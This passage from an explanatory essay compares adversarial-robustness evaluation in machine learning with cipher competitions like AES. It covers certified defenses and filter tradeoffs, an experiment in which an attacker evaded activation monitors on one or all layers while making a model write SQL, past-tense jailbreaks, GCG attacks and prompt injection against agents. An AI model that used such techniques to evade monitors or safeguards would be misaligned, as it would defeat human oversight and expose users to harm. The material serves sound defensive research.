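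An AES candidate stayed fixed during each phase of the competition and might end up protecting a whole government's data. Few targets in machine learning are both fixed and widely used. Millions of people use the leading commercial models, but developers keep changing them. The network in the MNIST challenge stayed the same for years, but nobody depended on it.

Sharing a model is also riskier than sharing a cipher. Everyone can use the same cipher safely because each user picks a different key. A model normally has no key, so an attacker can develop an attack on a copy, or on a similar model, and then use it against everyone who uses the model. Evans reports that images made to fool several available models also caused an unseen CIFAR-10 classifier to give the wrong label the attacker had chosen 63.3% of the time. For ImageNet the rate was only 3.4%.

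Evans and his colleagues tried to give a defense something like a key. Their detector compares the classifier's answer for a picture with its answers for simplified copies, including one in which every pixel becomes pure black or pure white. It flags the picture if the answers differ too much. The cutoff between black and white is normally 0.5. When the designers instead chose it at random from values around 0.5, an attacker who had prepared for three different cutoffs had to make changes 23% to 32% larger on average. The gain is real, but the designers measured it themselves, and it is small compared with that from one extra key bit, which doubles the number of possible keys.

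### Security that costs little usefulness

AES-256 has 14 rounds and AES-128 has 10, so AES-256 takes about 40% more work per block, but the recipient gets the same message. Designers can therefore make a cipher much stronger than it needs to be to resist any known attack, and the only drawback for users is that it takes more time and power. Carlini told Cognitive Revolution that machine learning is harder because a model has to be useful first and resistant to attack second.

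He explained the conflict with what he called a useful intuition that may not be correct. A classifier trained to separate dogs from cats may rely on the fine texture of the fur. Texture does distinguish the animals in ordinary photographs, but an attacker can change it slightly without changing what a person sees. Adversarial training discourages the model from using such details, so it loses information that helped it with ordinary pictures.

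Defenses for language models also make the models less useful. PIGuard, for example, nearly halved the number of tasks that Gemini completed. Making a filter stricter stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests, a tradeoff that doesn't exist with ciphers.

An attacker also needs a useful result, and a defense can exploit this. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, described an experiment in which an attacker tried to make a language model write SQL, a language for querying databases, without alerting detectors that monitored the model's internal activity. The attacker evaded a detector on one layer and still got good SQL. The attacker could also evade detectors on every layer, but then the SQL was bad. A test that recorded only whether the detectors raised an alarm would have missed this benefit of monitoring every layer.

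### Attacks that carry over

Cryptanalysts usually build on earlier attacks. The attack on Square also worked on several rounds of Rijndael, and anyone who designs a block cipher today has a long list of known techniques to check. Attacks on image classifiers carry over to new defenses in much the same way. Carlini described the early years as an exchange in which each new kind of defense required a new kind of attack. By about the 95th defense, attackers could reuse an old attack. He quoted a reviewer who had faulted a paper for using existing techniques to break several defenses.

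Understanding an attack technique well helps cipher designers more than it helps designers of machine learning defenses. A cipher's designer can often prove that the technique will not beat brute force on a new design, while the designer of a classifier usually has to run the attack to find out whether it works.

Attacks on language models are harder to reuse. Nasr and colleagues recall that simple programs using little compute could break image defenses far better than any human. Programs that attack language models are slow and need careful tuning. GCG, which is widely used, takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to find a string of 20 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Some methods transfer; for example, agents developed the programs in *Claudini* on unrelated models, and those programs then beat MetaSecAlign. But testers cannot yet run a standard set of attacks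 on a language model and expect it to find most of the weaknesses.

### A body whose choice people adopt

NIST promised to standardize the cipher that won the AES competition. Nobody has made such a promise for a machine learning defense, so attackers know that few people will depend on whichever defense wins a contest.

A government could create this condition by deciding to, but it could not produce an exact definition of harm that way. It would still have to choose what to standardize. NIST expected AES to last at least 30 years, while developers replace their language models every few months. An agency could approve a way of training or filtering models instead of a particular model, but each company's version would then need its own test, because two models trained by the same method can have different weaknesses. The agency would also need people's trust, which a standards body can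 easily lose even after a successful competition, as the argument over Keccak's capacity showed.

### Problems that already meet most conditions

For classifiers tested against bounded changes to their inputs, the rules are exact, attacks carry over from one defense to another, and anyone can download a copy of the model that won't change during testing. In 2021 Carlini named two ideas that attackers had not broken: adversarial training, which had survived re-testing, and certified defenses, which come with a proof of robustness.

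One common certified defense is randomized smoothing. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. If that label wins a large majority, a small change to the picture cannot overturn the vote. In the simplest version, no change smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can do so. Here R is an L2 distance, σ is the strength of the noise, and p is the share of noisy copies that receive the winning label. Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. In the 224-pixel picture described earlier, an attacker who spread such a change evenly would alter each value by 0.003, less than one brightness level out of 255. Stronger noise extends the guarantee but also makes the pictures harder to recognize, so the conflict with usefulness returns.

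Certified defenses have nonetheless come further than many expected. In 2022 Carlini said certified robustness on ImageNet was the result that surprised him most. He compared six years of training robust networks with using a single diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise.

For small networks, a program can check every allowed change exactly. Evans describes how. A typical unit in a network takes a number x and outputs y, which equals x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. If x always lies between l (which is negative) and u, a variable a that can only be 0 or 1 captures the unit in four inequalities:

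y ≥ x, y ≥ 0, y ≤ x − l(1 − a), y ≤ u·a

Setting a = 1 forces y = x, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0. A solver searches for values that satisfy the inequalities for the whole network and produce a wrong label. If there are none, no adversarial example exists within the limit. For a network with k such units, the solver may have to consider up to 2^k combinations. The defender has to do this exponential work, whereas with a cipher the attacker does. Solvers often need far less work in practice.

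When neither method gives an exact answer, Schwinn and colleagues suggest using attacks and proofs together. An attack gives a lower bound on the worst possible damage, and a proof gives an upper bound. If the two bounds are close, readers know how robust the model is without relying on the designer's skill as an attacker.

An organizer could therefore run something close to the AES competition for these classifiers today. Each team would state a distance and supply a proof, outsiders would look for errors in the proofs and the code, and the judges would choose the most accurate classifier in which no errors were found. NIST likewise chose among five unbroken finalists largely by how well they ran. But the winner would protect only against small changes. Carlini asked in 2022 who the adversary in this research even was, and called for more attacks and defenses on practical systems.

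### Simpler objectives for language models

In February 2025 Schwinn and colleagues proposed giving language model research targets that are as easy to measure as a wrong label. Researchers could test whether an attacker can make a model use a slur rather than whether the attacker can make it do anything harmful, because software can detect slurs far more reliably than harm in general. Separate tests would cover other kinds of harm, so that a company's policy on copyright, for example, would not affect its score on toxic language.

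They also suggest training a model to keep a key secret unless the user enters a particular hidden input. Everyone could then agree whether an attack had succeeded, since the model either outputs the key or does not. Companies could provide such models, protected the same way as their commercial products, without revealing how the protection works.

The hidden input would also help testers interpret failed attacks. They would know that at least one successful input exists, so an attack program that finds nothing has certainly missed something. Cryptanalysts get the same kind of check from ciphers with only a few rounds. The organizers would have to choose the input carefully, though, because a long random string would amount to a password, and testers would learn nothing about the program's ability from its failure to guess it.

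Schwinn and colleagues take several objections seriously. Real attackers face filters and monitoring as well as a model, so a defense might pass the simple test and fail in use. People found that they could get past most leading models by putting a harmful request into the past tense, a weakness that automatic attacks on narrow targets had not revealed. Models may also improve so quickly that results on simple problems become useless. Schwinn and colleagues therefore intend the proposal to supplement realistic tests, and it would be most useful for comparing attack methods.

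Their advice to reviewers is riskier. They want reviewers to discourage attacks that lack public code or fall outside an established test framework. This would make results easier to repeat, but it might also discourage attacks adapted to a single defense, which they otherwise value.

### Computer security as a better model

Nasr and colleagues argue that testing language model defenses has more in common with computer security than with the older image research. Image researchers had strong automatic attacks and clear definitions, while computer security experts often write an attack by hand for one system. Nasr and colleagues therefore ask designers to spend time trying to break their own defenses by hand and to release versions that other people can easily query.

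Security engineers also plan for parts of a system to fail. Carlini told Cognitive Revolution that the most likely outcome was that models would stay roughly as vulnerable as they were and people would have to build safe systems around them. Companies already do this with employees, for instance by having a second person review each code change. His example for an AI agent was a rule in the surrounding software that stops it from typing into any box marked as a password field. The software enforces that rule no matter how a prompt injection affects the model.

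Such a rule has some of the properties that make ciphers testable. Outsiders can say exactly what would break it, and they could publish attacks on it without access to the model's weights. The rule also stays the same when the company retrains the model. But it makes the agent less useful, since the user has to enter every password. Carlini acknowledged that it also fails on a website that builds its own password box without the usual marking.

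The other standard approach is to layer several defenses. Carlini compared the layers to the rounds of a block cipher, where an attacker may get through a few but not all. As with combined encryption schemes, layers protect well only if their flaws are independent. Nasr and colleagues bypassed language model filters even when several were combined, though they still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

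Models fall far short of even the standards of computer security. The lowest attack success rate in the comparison that Schneier quoted was 2.0% within 15 attempts, for Claude Opus 5, or about 2^-5.6. In Carlini's table, a computer system counts as broken at 2^-20, or about one in a million. To reach even that level, the software around the model would have to stop all but about one in 20,000 of the attacks that succeed against the model.
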